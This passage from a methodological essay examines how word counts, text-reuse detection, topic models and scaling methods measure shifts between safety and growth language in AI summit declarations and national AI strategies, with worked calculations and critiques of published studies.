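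The ten good matches may not belong in the safety category. Security usually means protection against attackers, such as people who steal a model or trick it into misbehaving, while safety also covers unintended harm, including loss of control. New Delhi's signatories wrote about "the importance of security in AI systems" and did not mention loss of control. Researchers who count safety and security as one subject will find that New Delhi gave it less attention, while those who count them separately will find that security replaced safety.

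Poor recall is harder to notice, because the missing passages never appear in the results. The most alarming sentence in the Bletchley text, about "serious, even catastrophic, harm", scores zero because it doesn't contain "safe", "safety" or "risk". The developers' promise in the 2026 Paris declaration to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" also scores zero, though it may be the most concrete safety promise in any of the five texts. A search for all words starting with "safe", including after a hyphen, would find this promise and a reference to "safeguards" in the same declaration, raising the 2026 count from 6 to 8. The Seoul count would rise from 12 to 13, also because of "safeguards".

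Abraham's sustainability count has the same problem. It covers "sustainable", "environment" and "carbon", and falls from 9 in Paris to 0 in New Delhi. But the New Delhi declaration has a section on AI's demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, in which the signatories call for "energy efficient AI systems". The declaration therefore still covers much of the subject without using the counted words. The count for the 2025 Paris statement also includes "sustainable growth", which appears in a sentence about jobs. Similarly, Abraham's count of words that start with "open" is zero for New Delhi, although that text mentions "Open-source AI applications".

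The most serious gap in the hand counts above is in the growth list, which lacks "adoption". Adding "adopt", "adopted" and "adoption" gives these results:

| Text | Matches | What the matches are about |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 0 | |
| Seoul leaders | 1 | The UN's adoption of a resolution |
| Paris 2025 | 1 | The UN's adoption of the Global Digital Compact |
| New Delhi | 7 | Six about using AI, one about technical security solutions |
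| Paris 2026 | 4 | All about using AI |

The growth frame does shift when it includes the word "adoption." None of the first three declarations uses the word for the spread of AI, while both 2026 declarations do so repeatedly. The signatories in November 2026 returned to discussing risk but kept the language of adoption, so their declaration is not a simple return to Bletchley. However, only someone who had already read the New Delhi text would think to include "adoption," and a word list built that way will naturally find what its author noticed. Fixing the list on one set of documents and testing it on another would address this, but that is difficult with only five declarations.

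Larger projects use software to check the matches. Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026) studied how 1.1 million online news articles from November 2022 to June 2026 framed the governance of generative AI. They sorted the articles into six frames, beginning with keyword lists in nine languages (318 terms in English, 959 in all). A language model then turned text into strings of numbers that represent its meaning, and the program confirmed a frame only if those numbers were close enough. A check like this should remove false matches such as "food security" and the adoption of UN resolutions. It does much less for recall because it only examines what the keywords have already found, so the "catastrophic harm" sentence would still need its own keyword.

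### One sentence in two declarations

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations both use the phrase "deepening our understanding". At Bletchley the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Risks" became "security aspects", and "especially urgent" became "important". The New Delhi text also dropped the reference to addressing the risks and moved the statement from the main point of a sentence to an introductory clause. A word count records only the first of these changes, as one fewer "risk" and one more "security".

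Programs for text-reuse detection can find such pairs automatically. They usually start by cutting each text into overlapping runs of a few words. With runs of three, the Bletchley phrase gives five: "deepening our understanding", "our understanding of", "understanding of these", "of these potential" and "these potential risks". The New Delhi phrase, up to "aspects", gives six. Two runs occur in both, and there are nine different runs altogether, so the overlap is

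shared runs ÷ all different runs = 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.22

Two unrelated phrases would normally score zero, so 0.22 is enough to mark the pair for a closer look. The program then lines the phrases up word by word, much as biologists line up stretches of DNA. If it adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch, the first four words earn 8 points. The mismatch between "these" and "the" lowers the total to 7, and "potential" raises it to 9. "Risks" against "security" would lower it again, so the program stops and reports everything from "deepening" to "potential" as one passage with a substitution in the middle. A researcher can then read what follows the passage in each text, which is where the important difference lies in this case.

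The shared phrase "deepening our understanding of" doesn't prove that the Indian drafters worked from the Bletchley text, because it is ordinary diplomatic English that two people could easily write independently. The word "deepening" does not occur in the Seoul Declaration or the 2025 Paris statement, so the phrase did not pass from each summit to the next. Counting how often the phrase appears in a large collection of other diplomatic texts would help settle the matter, since the rarer it is there, the more likely it is that someone copied it.

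Text reuse supports much firmer conclusions when it is measured between drafts. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that the Council's secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' plenary. It is the same as the final version apart from a few corrected spellings and a blank for the number of countries, and the overlap of three-word runs is about 97%. The draft already includes the "security aspects" sentence and does not contain "safety" or "risk", so those words were left out before the leaders arrived.

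The Council of the EU had circulated a draft of the 2025 Paris statement in the same way, three days before that summit opened. All four word counts are the same in the draft and the final text. Only one sentence in the main text differs substantially. In the draft, the signatories said they had worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final text they merely take note of discussions in international forums. Someone evidently objected to the mapping, but the change can be seen only by comparing the two versions.

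### How large are the two changes?

On 21 May 2024, leaders in Seoul adopted a declaration and an annex with the same eleven signatories. The declaration has 17.6 safety words per 1,000, while the annex, which is about 430 words long and focuses on safety research, has 34.8. A twofold difference between documents can therefore come from their purpose alone.

By that standard, the fall in safety words from 13.2 at Bletchley to 7.5 in the 2025 Paris statement is too small to prove anything. The fall in "risk" over the same period, from 15.9 to 1.3, is more than twelvefold and far outside that range. The absence of "safety" in New Delhi is also hard to attribute to chance. At the 2025 Paris rate, a text of that length would contain about seven safety words, and chance alone would turn seven into zero only about once in a thousand texts. By the same reasoning, chance is unlikely to explain the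 rise in "risk" from no mentions in New Delhi to 13 in Paris nine months later.

The wording changed twice. The first change began earlier than discussion of New Delhi suggests, because "risk" had almost disappeared by February 2025 and "safety" followed a year later. In the second, "risk" recovered almost fully and "safety" about halfway, but "rights" did not return and appears in neither 2026 declaration.

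Word counts don't explain why these changes happened. Seven states signed both 2026 declarations, and the frequency of "risk" rose from zero in the first to 14.8 per 1,000 words in the second, nine months later. That rise doesn't show whether any of the seven had changed its views.

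## What can topic models find in national AI strategies?

National strategies would need a much longer dictionary than the summit declarations. A collection of 31 strategies has about 440,000 words, roughly a hundred times as many as the five declarations together, and governments describe similar plans in different words. A topic model doesn't need a dictionary. The researcher supplies the texts and usually the number of topics, and the program returns groups of words that tend to occur together, with an estimate of how much of each text belongs to each group.

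### How LDA works backwards from the words

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the standard topic model, known as LDA. It treats documents as if they were written by a simple random process. Each topic is a list of every word in the corpus with a probability for each. An author first chooses a mixture of topics for a document, say 70% regulation and 30% education. For each word, the author then picks a topic at random in those proportions and draws a word according to that topic's probabilities.

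Nobody writes like this, but the story gives every word a probability:

P(word w in document d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × φ(k, w)

θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in document d, φ(k, w) is the probability of word w in topic k, and Σₖ sums over all topics. Suppose "risk" has a probability of 3% in the regulation topic and 0.1% in the education topic. In this document, which is 70% regulation and 30% education, its probability is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0213, or about 21 uses per 1,000 words.

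In practice the researcher has only the words, so the program has to work backwards to the values of θ and φ that make those words likely. Take three passages from an imaginary strategy:

1. "We will test for risk, and test again if the risk remains."
2. "We will invest in skills, because skills attract investment."
3. "We will invest in the skills to test for risk."

This example counts only the words "test", "risk", "invest" and "skill", with "investment" counted as "invest". Passage 1 has "test" and "risk" twice each, passage 2 has "invest" and "skill" twice each, and passage 3 has each of the four words once. If one topic is made up equally of "test" and "risk" and another equally of "invest" and "skill", each word in passages 1 and 2 has a probability of 1/2. Passage 3 is half one topic and half the other, so each of its words has a probability of 1/4. The probability of all twelve words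 is then (1/2)⁸ × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 65,536. With a single topic covering the four words equally, it would be (1/4)¹², or about 1 in 16.8 million. The words are therefore 256 times as likely with two topics as with one.

A real corpus has too many possible versions to compare one by one. A common shortcut, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word to a random topic and then revises the assignments one word at a time. For each word, it gives every topic a weight:

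weight of topic k = (other words in this passage in k + α) × (other uses of this word in k + β) ÷ (all other words in k + Vβ)

V is the number of distinct words, and α and β are small constants that keep any topic from being ruled out. Suppose the program is reassigning "test" in passage 3, where "risk" is currently in the first topic and "invest" and "skill" are in the second. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first topic gets a weight of 1.5 × 2.1 ÷ 5.4 = 0.58, and the second gets 2.5 × 0.1 ÷ 6.4 = 0.04. The program picks the first topic with a probability of 94%, even though most of the passage's other words are in the second, because every other occurrence of "test" is assigned to the first. After thousands of such revisions, the assignments usually settle down. The result depends partly on the random start, so two runs on the same texts can produce different topics.

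### Adding dates, countries and subjects chosen in advance

LDA does not use information about who wrote a document or when. A researcher can average its topic shares by year afterwards, but the structural topic model (STM) includes this information in the model itself. STM predicts a document's topic shares from facts such as its date and country, then adjusts the prediction using the document's words. The words mostly determine the topic shares of a long strategy, but the prediction has more influence on a very short text, which makes short texts from the same year look more alike than they are.

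For a study of change, the relationship to estimate is roughly this:

topic share = country's usual level + b × year + noise

The number b is the shift. The model includes each country's usual level to remove the composition effect, the apparent shift that comes from different countries publishing in different years. This works only if enough countries have published at least twice.

BERTopic, which Grootendorst published in 2022, works with meanings more than with words. A language model turns each sentence or paragraph into an embedding, a string of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program compresses these strings, groups passages that lie close together, and usually leaves stray passages ungrouped. Only then does it look for words to describe each group:

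score of a word in a group = uses in the group × ln(1 + average words per group ÷ uses in all groups)

If the groups average 1,000 words, and "risk" occurs 20 times in one group and 25 times overall, it scores 20 × ln(41), or about 74, in that group. "AI", with 30 uses in the group and 120 overall, scores about 67, so "risk" ranks higher despite appearing less often. BERTopic could probably place the Bletchley sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which a dictionary of "safe" and "risk" misses, near other sentences about danger.

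With all of these models, the researcher learns what the topics are about only after fitting the model. *Keyword-Assisted Topic Models* (Eshima, Imai and Sasaki, 2024) presents keyATM, in which the researcher names some topics and gives each a few keywords beforehand. For example, a safety topic might have "misuse", "incident" and "safety", and a growth topic "adoption", "investment" and "startup". The model treats each word in the safety topic as drawn either from the keyword list or from the full vocabulary, so it can learn other safety words that appear alongside the keywords. The researcher can also add topics without keywords to cover other subjects. Keywords suit a question about safety and growth because the subjects stay the same when someone adds texts from a new year. As with a dictionary, though, the researcher can miss important words, and leaving out "adoption" would give the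 model a worse starting point.

None of the AI policy studies described below used keyATM. The closest is *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, which used seed words to steer BERTopic towards chosen subjects in American documents.

### Which countries resemble each other

Most topic-model studies of AI strategies compare countries. One covers 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021. The researchers coded the texts by hand and found 13 functions of the state, such as research funding and regulation. They sorted these into three themes: development (the state leads), control (it regulates) and promotion (it supports private companies). They then ran LDA with three topics and gave them the same names. Control accounted for 39% of the text, development for 32% and promotion for 28%. Development made up over 70% of the Japanese, South Korean and Russian strategies, and control made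 up over 70% of the German, Dutch and Swedish ones.

To classify each country, the researchers averaged the hand-coded and LDA shares, which could differ widely. LDA assigned over 70% of New Zealand's strategy to control, yet the average placed the country in the promotion group, so the hand coding must have given promotion a large share. The average hides this disagreement, which readers would need to know about before trusting either figure.

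The largest study, *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023), comes from the George Mason University team that gathered the Stimson Center collection mentioned earlier. The team used ensemble LDA, which runs LDA many times and keeps only the topics that recur across runs. They set the number of topics at 15, and eight appear in their results for the 54 national plans. The countries formed clusters, including an EU cluster, a Latin American cluster led by Spain, and a cluster of Britain and mostly former British territories. The United States, China and Japan shared a topic with words such as "workforce", "hardware" and "benchmark".

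The hand-coding study, by contrast, had put China and Japan under development and the United States under promotion. Both groupings could be right, because the two teams used different texts and different numbers of topics. Even within the George Mason project, the grouping depended on the corpus. OECD's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’*, the team's later summary, reports that the three countries no longer shared a topic after the team added 167 documents from ministries, agencies and commissions. Nearly three-quarters of all countries then concentrated on three topics: basic infrastructure, regulation and contracts.

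Neither study measured change. The George Mason team included updated versions of several national plans but combined each country's versions, so it could not compare earlier texts with later ones.

### Which studies measure change

Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, applied an STM to the AI policies of 33 countries. They found six common narratives, whose salience varied over time and between countries. They finished the work by mid-2022, before ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, so their results don't cover the move away from safety that commentators later described.

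*From patterns to meaning* (Guenduez, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 policies from 27 countries, up to 2023. It splits them into 250-word passages and settles on three frames: exploiting the potential of AI, building capacity, and developing human-centred AI. The model includes each document's country and year, and a chart tracks the frames over time. But at most four countries can have more than one document, so almost all of the movement in the chart comes from different countries publishing in different years, at an average of four or five documents a year.

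*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) examines eight documents and finds that the dominant themes shifted from ethical AI and data governance before the EU AI Act of 2024 to enforcement and compliance afterwards. Attention to the environment and the future of work declined, while risk and data protection stayed prominent throughout.

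The study ran BERTopic separately on each document, which produced 227 clusters, about 14% of them too muddled to interpret. Two experts assigned up to three themes to each of the rest, using 100 themes in all. A cluster about risk in a 2019 guideline is therefore linked to one in the 2024 Act only because people gave both the same name, not by the model, so the trend is in hand-assigned labels. It also follows the EU's legislative calendar, as it would in the larger corpus described earlier.

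Golpayegani and colleagues' 2026 study compares the EU with other supranational bodies, using the small, EU-heavy corpus of 13 documents described earlier. It reports change over time only within the EU texts. The team found 100 topic labels in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. The non-EU texts gave more space to sustainable development and global cooperation.

This study also allows a rough check on what topic models miss. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand and found 75 concepts. Combining these with the 132 distinct topic labels yielded 157 different concepts. This implies that about 25 of the hand codes, or a third, had no counterpart among the topics, even though the model covered more than twice as many documents.

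*National Quantum Strategies* (2026) offers a closer model for measuring change in AI strategies, though it covers quantum technology. Goorney, Aslan and colleagues used BERTopic to sort 12,786 paragraphs into 12 topics. The paragraphs came from 62 documents from 20 countries, published between 1999 and 2024. They calculated each topic's share of each document and fitted a straight line to the shares over time. Innovation, industry and investment gained about 1.4 percentage points a year, while quantum physics and information theory lost about 1.3.

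This is the same kind of shift, from a technical concern to growth, that commentators saw in AI. A similar study of AI strategies would have the same weaknesses. In this one, only 16 of the 62 documents are national strategies, and 23 are reports that governments commissioned from outsiders. The fitted line puts the innovation topic's share at -4.6% in 1999, which is impossible. Goorney and colleagues wanted to account for differences between countries but had too few repeated documents from each, and they suggest this may become possible in another decade.

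| Study | Texts | Model | Topics | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guenduez and Mettler | AI policies of 33 countries | STM | 6 | Change and differences between countries |
| Guenduez and colleagues | 31 policies, 27 countries, 2017–2023 | STM | 3 | Both, but few countries have two texts |
| Hand-coding and LDA study | 31 national strategies, 2017–2021 | LDA | 3 | Differences between countries |
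| Singh and colleagues | 54 national plans and 167 other documents | Ensemble LDA | 15 set for national plans, 8 in the results | Differences between countries |
| Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025 | 8 EU documents, 2019–2025 | BERTopic | 227 clusters, 100 themes | Change within the EU |
| Golpayegani and colleagues, 2026 | 13 supranational documents, 2018–2025 | BERTopic | 132 labels | Differences between bodies; change for the EU only |
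| Goorney and colleagues | 62 quantum documents, 1999–2024 | BERTopic | 12 | Change, without country effects |

No study in the table covers national AI strategies published after 2023, so topic models have not yet provided direct evidence on whether governments shifted their priorities from safety to growth between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

### How the researcher's choices shape the topics

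The number of concerns governments appear to have depends largely on how many topics researchers set the model to find. Guenduez found six narratives with one co-author and three frames with other colleagues, using the same method on the same kind of document. In the three-frame study, the researchers compared models with 3, 6, 9 and 15 topics and chose the smallest because it gave a high-level overview. That is a sensible reason, but a model chosen this way cannot show that governments have only three ways of talking about AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* uses exactly ten topics per policy area, partly to match the maximum number of variables in its scoring scheme.

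The number of topics matters when studying change because broad topics can hide shifts in priorities. If security testing and privacy share a topic, the results will show no change when a government replaces one with the other. With 15 topics, the same replacement might appear as a fall in one topic and a rise in another.

The way researchers prepare the texts also affects the result. They usually delete very common words, called stop words, and often cut words back to a stem so that related forms count as one. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing for Unsupervised Learning*, considered seven such yes-or-no choices, which together allow 128 ways of preparing the same texts. They showed that the choice among them could change the conclusions.

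Stemming, which shortens related words to a common form, could affect the results for AI documents. The most widely used English stemmer reduces "secure" and "security" to "secur", but it turns "safety" into "safeti" and leaves "safe" alone. A program that uses it will count "safe" and "safety" as separate words, which makes security look more common relative to safety than it is. Guenduez and colleagues deleted "policy" because it was too common to distinguish topics, yet its stem, "polici", is among the top words of their third topic. The program may have stemmed the text before the deletion step, so that "policy" no longer matched anything, or the published list may come from an earlier run.

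Topics can also reflect features of the documents unrelated to priorities. In *FutureLens* (2026), a study of topics in research papers, one topic consisted of "et", "al" and publication years. The George Mason results contain milder cases. The main American topic in the larger collection includes "FDA" and "NIST", the names of two US agencies, so it mostly identifies the country that wrote the text. Singh and colleagues interpreted another topic as being about economic organisation, although its top ten words include "subsection", "paragraph", "figure" and "cent".

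Translation causes the same problem. The word "axis" helped define the topic that Spain shared with Latin American countries, and Singh and colleagues traced it to a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, which here means broad objectives. In the later OECD article, the team's leader suggested that Latin American governments had picked up this emphasis from Spain, as an example of countries learning from each other. That may be true, but a shared language and translation program could have produced the same cluster without any such learning. Comparing the Spanish and Portuguese originals separately would help distinguish these explanations.

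In *FutureLens*, one topic's share was 10.4 percentage points higher in the last year than in the first, but there was no upward trend in the years between. Comparing only the strategies of 2019 and 2025 could easily make such a difference look like a shift in priorities.

### Coherence scores and labels

Researchers often use automatic scores to choose between models. A coherence score measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other, on the assumption that words that appear together make sense together. Singh and colleagues used such scores to select their final model. Guenduez and colleagues found that coherence fell as they added topics, and then had two coders compare the results.

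Several experiments suggest that automatic scores are weak evidence of a topic model's quality. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) asked people to spot a word that had been added to a topic's top words, such as "traffic" in "school, teacher, skill, talent, traffic". They found that models that were better at predicting unseen text often had topics that were harder for people to interpret. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) tested coherence scores instead, and found that these indicated one model was better than another in cases where human judges saw no clear difference.

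Researchers also choose the topic labels. In *From patterns to meaning*, the leading stems of the topic behind the human-centred AI frame include "ethic", "trustworthi", "ministri", "agenc" and "feder". "Human" is not in that topic's published top 20 on either of two rankings, but it is in the top 20 of the topic behind the frame about exploiting AI's potential. The coders also read ten representative paragraphs for each topic, so they based the label on more than a word list. Still, a reader who sees only a chart showing that human-centred AI has risen might reasonably think that governments wrote more about people, when they may have written more about ministries and guidelines.

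Researchers can change their interpretation of a topic model without changing the model. In one version of the abstract of Guenduez and Mettler's paper, governments seek four roles: enabler, leader, regulator and user of AI. The journal's version includes only the first three.

### Why five declarations are too few

Topic models need many passages in which the same words can occur together. The five main summit declarations total about 4,400 words, which would make fewer than 18 passages of the length that Guenduez and colleagues used, compared with about 1,750 in their own corpus. By default, BERTopic requires at least ten sentences for a topic, and the declarations have about 150 sentences, assuming 30 words per sentence.

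With so little text, a topic model would probably group words by summit rather than by subject. "Inclusivity" recurs in the Seoul text and "adoption" in the New Delhi one, so each declaration might become its own topic. A chart would then show the Seoul topic disappearing in 2025, which would not help measure a change in priorities. One solution is to fit a model on several hundred national strategies and then use it to estimate topic shares in the declarations. These estimates would still be rough, because a single paragraph on energy could raise a topic's share of a 900-word declaration by ten percentage points.

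### Why a topic is not a frame

Even a clean topic measures only what a passage is about, while a frame also includes what the writer sees as the problem and the remedy. For example, the invented sentences "Binding rules for AI models will protect the public from harm" and "Simpler rules for AI models will help companies grow" are both about rules for AI models, so a topic model might well group them under regulation. But the first belongs to the safety frame and the second to the growth frame. Vance and Macron's exchange at the 2025 Paris summit would probably fall under one topic as well, although they took opposite positions.

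If governments switched from calling for stricter rules to calling for looser ones, the share of the regulation topic could stay the same, and the model would then miss the most important kind of shift. Embeddings reduce this problem only slightly, since "stricter rules" and "looser rules" are close in meaning in most respects. Golpayegani and colleagues (2026) noticed a related difficulty, that supranational bodies share terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI but attach different values to them.

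The opposite mistake is also possible. In the imaginary strategy above, the passage "We will invest in the skills to test for risk" is a safety promise, but LDA splits it equally between a risk topic and an investment topic. A government that paid for safety testing would then seem to care equally about safety and growth.

More topics can help, because a model with 50 topics might separate passages that present regulation as protection from those that present it as a burden. Many researchers also read passages from each topic and group the topics into frames by hand, as Guenduez and colleagues did. The frames then depend on the researchers' judgement, so they need to show that others would make the same judgements. Some researchers now use language models to make these judgements, which need the same check.

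### Testing topics on people

Researchers can best answer these criticisms by testing topics as measures before using them. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2022), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, designed tests that online workers or trained coders can do quickly. In one, people see several small groups of words and pick the group that comes from a different topic, which checks whether the topic holds together. In another, they see a passage and choose the best of four labels, which checks whether the researcher's name for the topic describes the passages in it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If people choose "safety" for 45 out of 50 passages that the model puts in the safety topic, the label is probably good. If they choose it for only 20, the researcher should rename or drop the topic.

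The studies of AI strategies include some human checks, though weaker ones. Guenduez and colleagues had two coders agree on labels through discussion, and three other researchers then reviewed them. The reviewers could already see the proposed labels, and agreeing with a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently. Golpayegani and colleagues (2025) compared BERTopic and LDA with a lawyer's hand coding of the AI Act and the EU's ethics guidelines, and found BERTopic more accurate. This comparison is useful but covers only two of the eight documents and does not test the labels on which the trend depends.

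To measure a shift, the tests would need to cover each period separately. Suppose people recognise the safety topic in 45 of 50 passages from 2019 strategies, but in only 25 of 50 from 2026, because governments have begun to write about "resilience" and "assurance" instead. A fall in the topic would then partly reflect a change of vocabulary. The tests should also include passages that the model left out of the safety topic, since people may find safety arguments in passages it put under defence, health or regulation. If two people read 100 passages from each of the two periods, they would make 400 short judgements in total, a few days' work for a small team.

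## Can texts be placed on a scale from safety to growth?

A topic model can show that a strategy is largely about regulation, but not whether its writers lean toward safety or growth. Scaling is meant to place texts on a line between the two, so that a researcher can say which of two declarations is closer to the growth end and by how much. Political scientists developed scaling mainly for parties, which most people already picture on a line from left to right. It is less obvious that safety and growth are two ends of one line, so anyone who scales AI texts this way has to assume it or test it.

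### A scale made from two counts

The simplest scale needs only two counts. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed it for manifesto sentences that human coders had already sorted into opposing categories. For AI declarations, let S be the number of safety and risk words in a text and G the number of growth and innovation words. Their formula then becomes:

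position = ln[(S + 0.5) ÷ (G + 0.5)]

Higher numbers mean more safety words for each growth word. The approximate standard error, which shows how far chance alone might move the result, is √[1/(S + 0.5) + 1/(G + 0.5)]. The Bletchley Declaration has 33 safety and risk words and 4 growth words, so its position is ln(33.5 ÷ 4.5), or +2.0. The hand counts from the five declarations give these positions:

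| Text | S | G | Position | Standard error | Position if "adopt" and "adoption" count as growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 33 | 4 | +2.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 16 | 5 | +1.1 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| Paris, 2025 | 7 | 4 | +0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 7 | −2.7 | 1.5 | −3.4 |
| Paris, 2026 | 19 | 3 | +1.7 | 0.6 | +1.0 |

Lowe and colleagues use a ratio because readers notice an added sentence less when a text already has many on the issue. If a manifesto had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, one more against would hardly register. If it had 10 and 4, one more might look like a change of policy. An older scale, (S − G) ÷ (S + G), runs from −1 to +1, so New Delhi, with no safety words, would score −1 whether it had one growth word or seventy. Another scale gives the difference as a percentage of the whole text, so a 200-sentence manifesto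 with 100 right-wing sentences and no left-wing ones scores 50, and drops to 40 if the party adds 50 sentences on unrelated subjects.

The log-ratio scale's results broadly match the usual account. Positions fall at each summit up to New Delhi, then return almost to the Bletchley level in the 2026 Paris declaration. The gap between Bletchley and the 2026 Paris declaration is 0.3, well within the margin of error. The gap between New Delhi and the 2026 Paris declaration is 4.4, with a standard error of 1.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

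New Delhi's exact position is much less reliable. Without the added 0.5, its score would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Adding 0.5 to both counts is standard practice and barely affects texts with many counted words, but it strongly affects a text with none on one side. Adding 0.1 instead would move New Delhi to −4.3, and adding 1 would move it to −2.1, while Bletchley would stay between 1.9 and 2.1. The standard error is also doubtful, because the approximation behind it needs about ten counted words and New Delhi has seven. For small counts, Lowe and colleagues recommend resampling the text many times, but no resample of the New Delhi text would contain a safety word.

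A cruder check avoids the formula. The 2025 Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration have 18 counted words between them. Seven are about safety or risk, all of them in the Paris statement. If seven of the 18 words were assigned to New Delhi at random, it would receive none about safety or risk about once in a hundred tries. So the fall between those two summits is probably real, although its size depends largely on the 0.5.

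The positions also depend on which words count as safety. If "secure" and "security" are included, New Delhi rises from −2.7 to −0.5 and the 2026 Paris declaration rises to +1.9. The gap between them shrinks from 4.4 to 2.4, but its standard error shrinks too, and the gap is still almost three times as large as the error. The shift towards safety therefore appears with either dictionary, but a statement such as "governments moved four points towards safety" would hold only with the original one.

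Zero has no special meaning on this scale. Lowe and colleagues warn against reading it as the political centre, and the warning applies even more to a homemade dictionary, because a longer list of growth words would lower every text's score. The 2025 Paris statement's score of +0.5 is therefore no evidence that its signatories leaned towards safety. It can only be compared with the scores of other texts counted in the same way.

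A position also doesn't show how much of the text it is based on. Lowe and colleagues therefore add a separate measure of importance, ln[(S + G + 1) ÷ N], where N is the length of the text. With length counted in words, Bletchley scores −3.4 and New Delhi −4.7, so words from the two lists make up about a quarter as large a share of the New Delhi text. New Delhi's position of −2.7 is on the growth side, but only about one word in 130 of its text is on the growth list.

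No government argues for unsafe AI, so a scale that measures support for safety needs something other than anti-safety sentences at its opposite end. Lowe and colleagues faced the same problem with the environment, which no party openly opposes. They quote a 1988 Danish Liberal manifesto: "Environmental policy should not result in Danish companies being worse off". They set environmental protection against economic productivity, and the resulting scale matched experts' ratings of the parties better than counting environmental sentences alone did. This is a good precedent for setting safety against growth. But a party that spares companies from environmental rules is choosing one goal over the other, whereas in the phrase "safe adoption" in the 2026 Paris declaration, "safe" counts toward safety and "adoption" toward growth, without any choice between them.

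### Letting the texts supply the words

Other scaling methods do away with the word lists. Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry published in 2003, learns from reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows, or is willing to assert. Suppose Bletchley is the reference for safety, at +1, and New Delhi the reference for growth, at −1. The program gives each word a score from its rates in the two texts:

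word score = Σᵣ P(r | w) × A(r), where P(r | w) = F(w, r) ÷ Σᵣ F(w, r)

F(w, r) is the rate of word w in reference text r, and A(r) is the position assigned to that text. P(r | w) is the probability that someone who came across the word was reading text r. A new text's score is then the average score of its words:

text score = Σ_w F(w, new text) × word score

F is the word's share of all scored words in the new text. Five groups of words are enough to show the arithmetic.

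| Words | Rate per 1,000, Bletchley | Rate per 1,000, New Delhi | Word score | Uses in Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 13.2 | 0 | +1 | 6 |
| risk, risks | 15.9 | 0 | +1 | 13 |
| secure, security | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.66 | 4 |
| growth, innovation, innovative | 3.5 | 7.7 | −0.37 | 3 |
| adopt, adopted, adoption | 0 | 7.7 | −1 | 4 |

The 30 uses in the 2026 Paris declaration average +0.37, which is on the Bletchley side of the midpoint. "Security" scores as a growth word only because the New Delhi signatories used it more.

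A real run scores every word, which produces stranger results. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs and never in the Bletchley Declaration. Wordscores would therefore give it −1, which would move the score of a future declaration announcing voluntary safety tests towards growth. "Chakras", the Indian organisers' name for the summit's themes, would also get −1. The program also has to ignore any word that is in neither reference text. In the 2026 declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, the ignored words would include "misalignment", "whistleblowers" and "abliteration" (stripping out a model's trained refusals), which are some of the strongest evidence of renewed concern.

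Ordinary words such as "the" score close to zero and pull every text's score towards the middle. If the other 850 words in the 2026 declaration averaged zero, its score would fall from +0.37 to about +0.01. Users of Wordscores usually rescale the scores so that the new texts are spread as widely as the reference texts. This means a text's final score can change when someone adds another text to the batch.

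Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It treats the number of times a word occurs in a text as a random count from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. The expected count of word j in text i is:

expected count = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

α allows for the length of the text and ψ for how common the word is. β is the word's weight, meaning how sharply its use changes along the line, and ω is the text's position. Suppose "risk" would occur four times in a text at position 0 and has a weight of 1.5. At position +1, the expected count is 4 × e^1.5, or about 18, and at −1 it is slightly under one. "The" has a weight near zero and occurs at much the same rate everywhere. The program guesses the positions, finds the word weights that fit them best, uses those weights to improve the positions, and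 repeats this until the numbers settle. The researcher only chooses which end is which.

This works if one underlying line explains most of the differences in wording between the texts. For manifestos from one country in one period, that line is often left to right, because parties write the same kind of document about the same subjects. For AI texts it could easily be something else:

- The line could be the kind of document. Ministers and leaders at Seoul wrote very different texts on consecutive days, and a program that saw both would have to put them some distance apart.
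- It could be the subject. A strategy mainly about hospitals has a different vocabulary from one mainly about chips, whatever either government thinks of safety.
- It could be the date. Strategies from 2019 don't mention generative AI or frontier models, because hardly anyone used those terms. Wordfish might arrange the strategies neatly by year, and the chart would look like a steady change in priorities.

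The last of these is the most dangerous, because the false result would look exactly like the one the researcher hoped for. Checking the words with the largest weights helps. If "generative" is at one end and "deep learning" at the other, the scale probably reflects when the texts were written. Fitting the model separately to each kind of text removes some of the other problems but leaves smaller samples.

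Wordfish also assumes that words occur independently of each other, which is untrue when a declaration repeats a slogan. The Seoul leaders used theirs five times, and the model would treat each use as separate evidence. A more basic problem is that there are only five declarations. If they contain 1,000 distinct words, Wordfish has to estimate 2,000 word parameters from 5,000 counts, most of them zeros.

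### Scoring meaning instead of words

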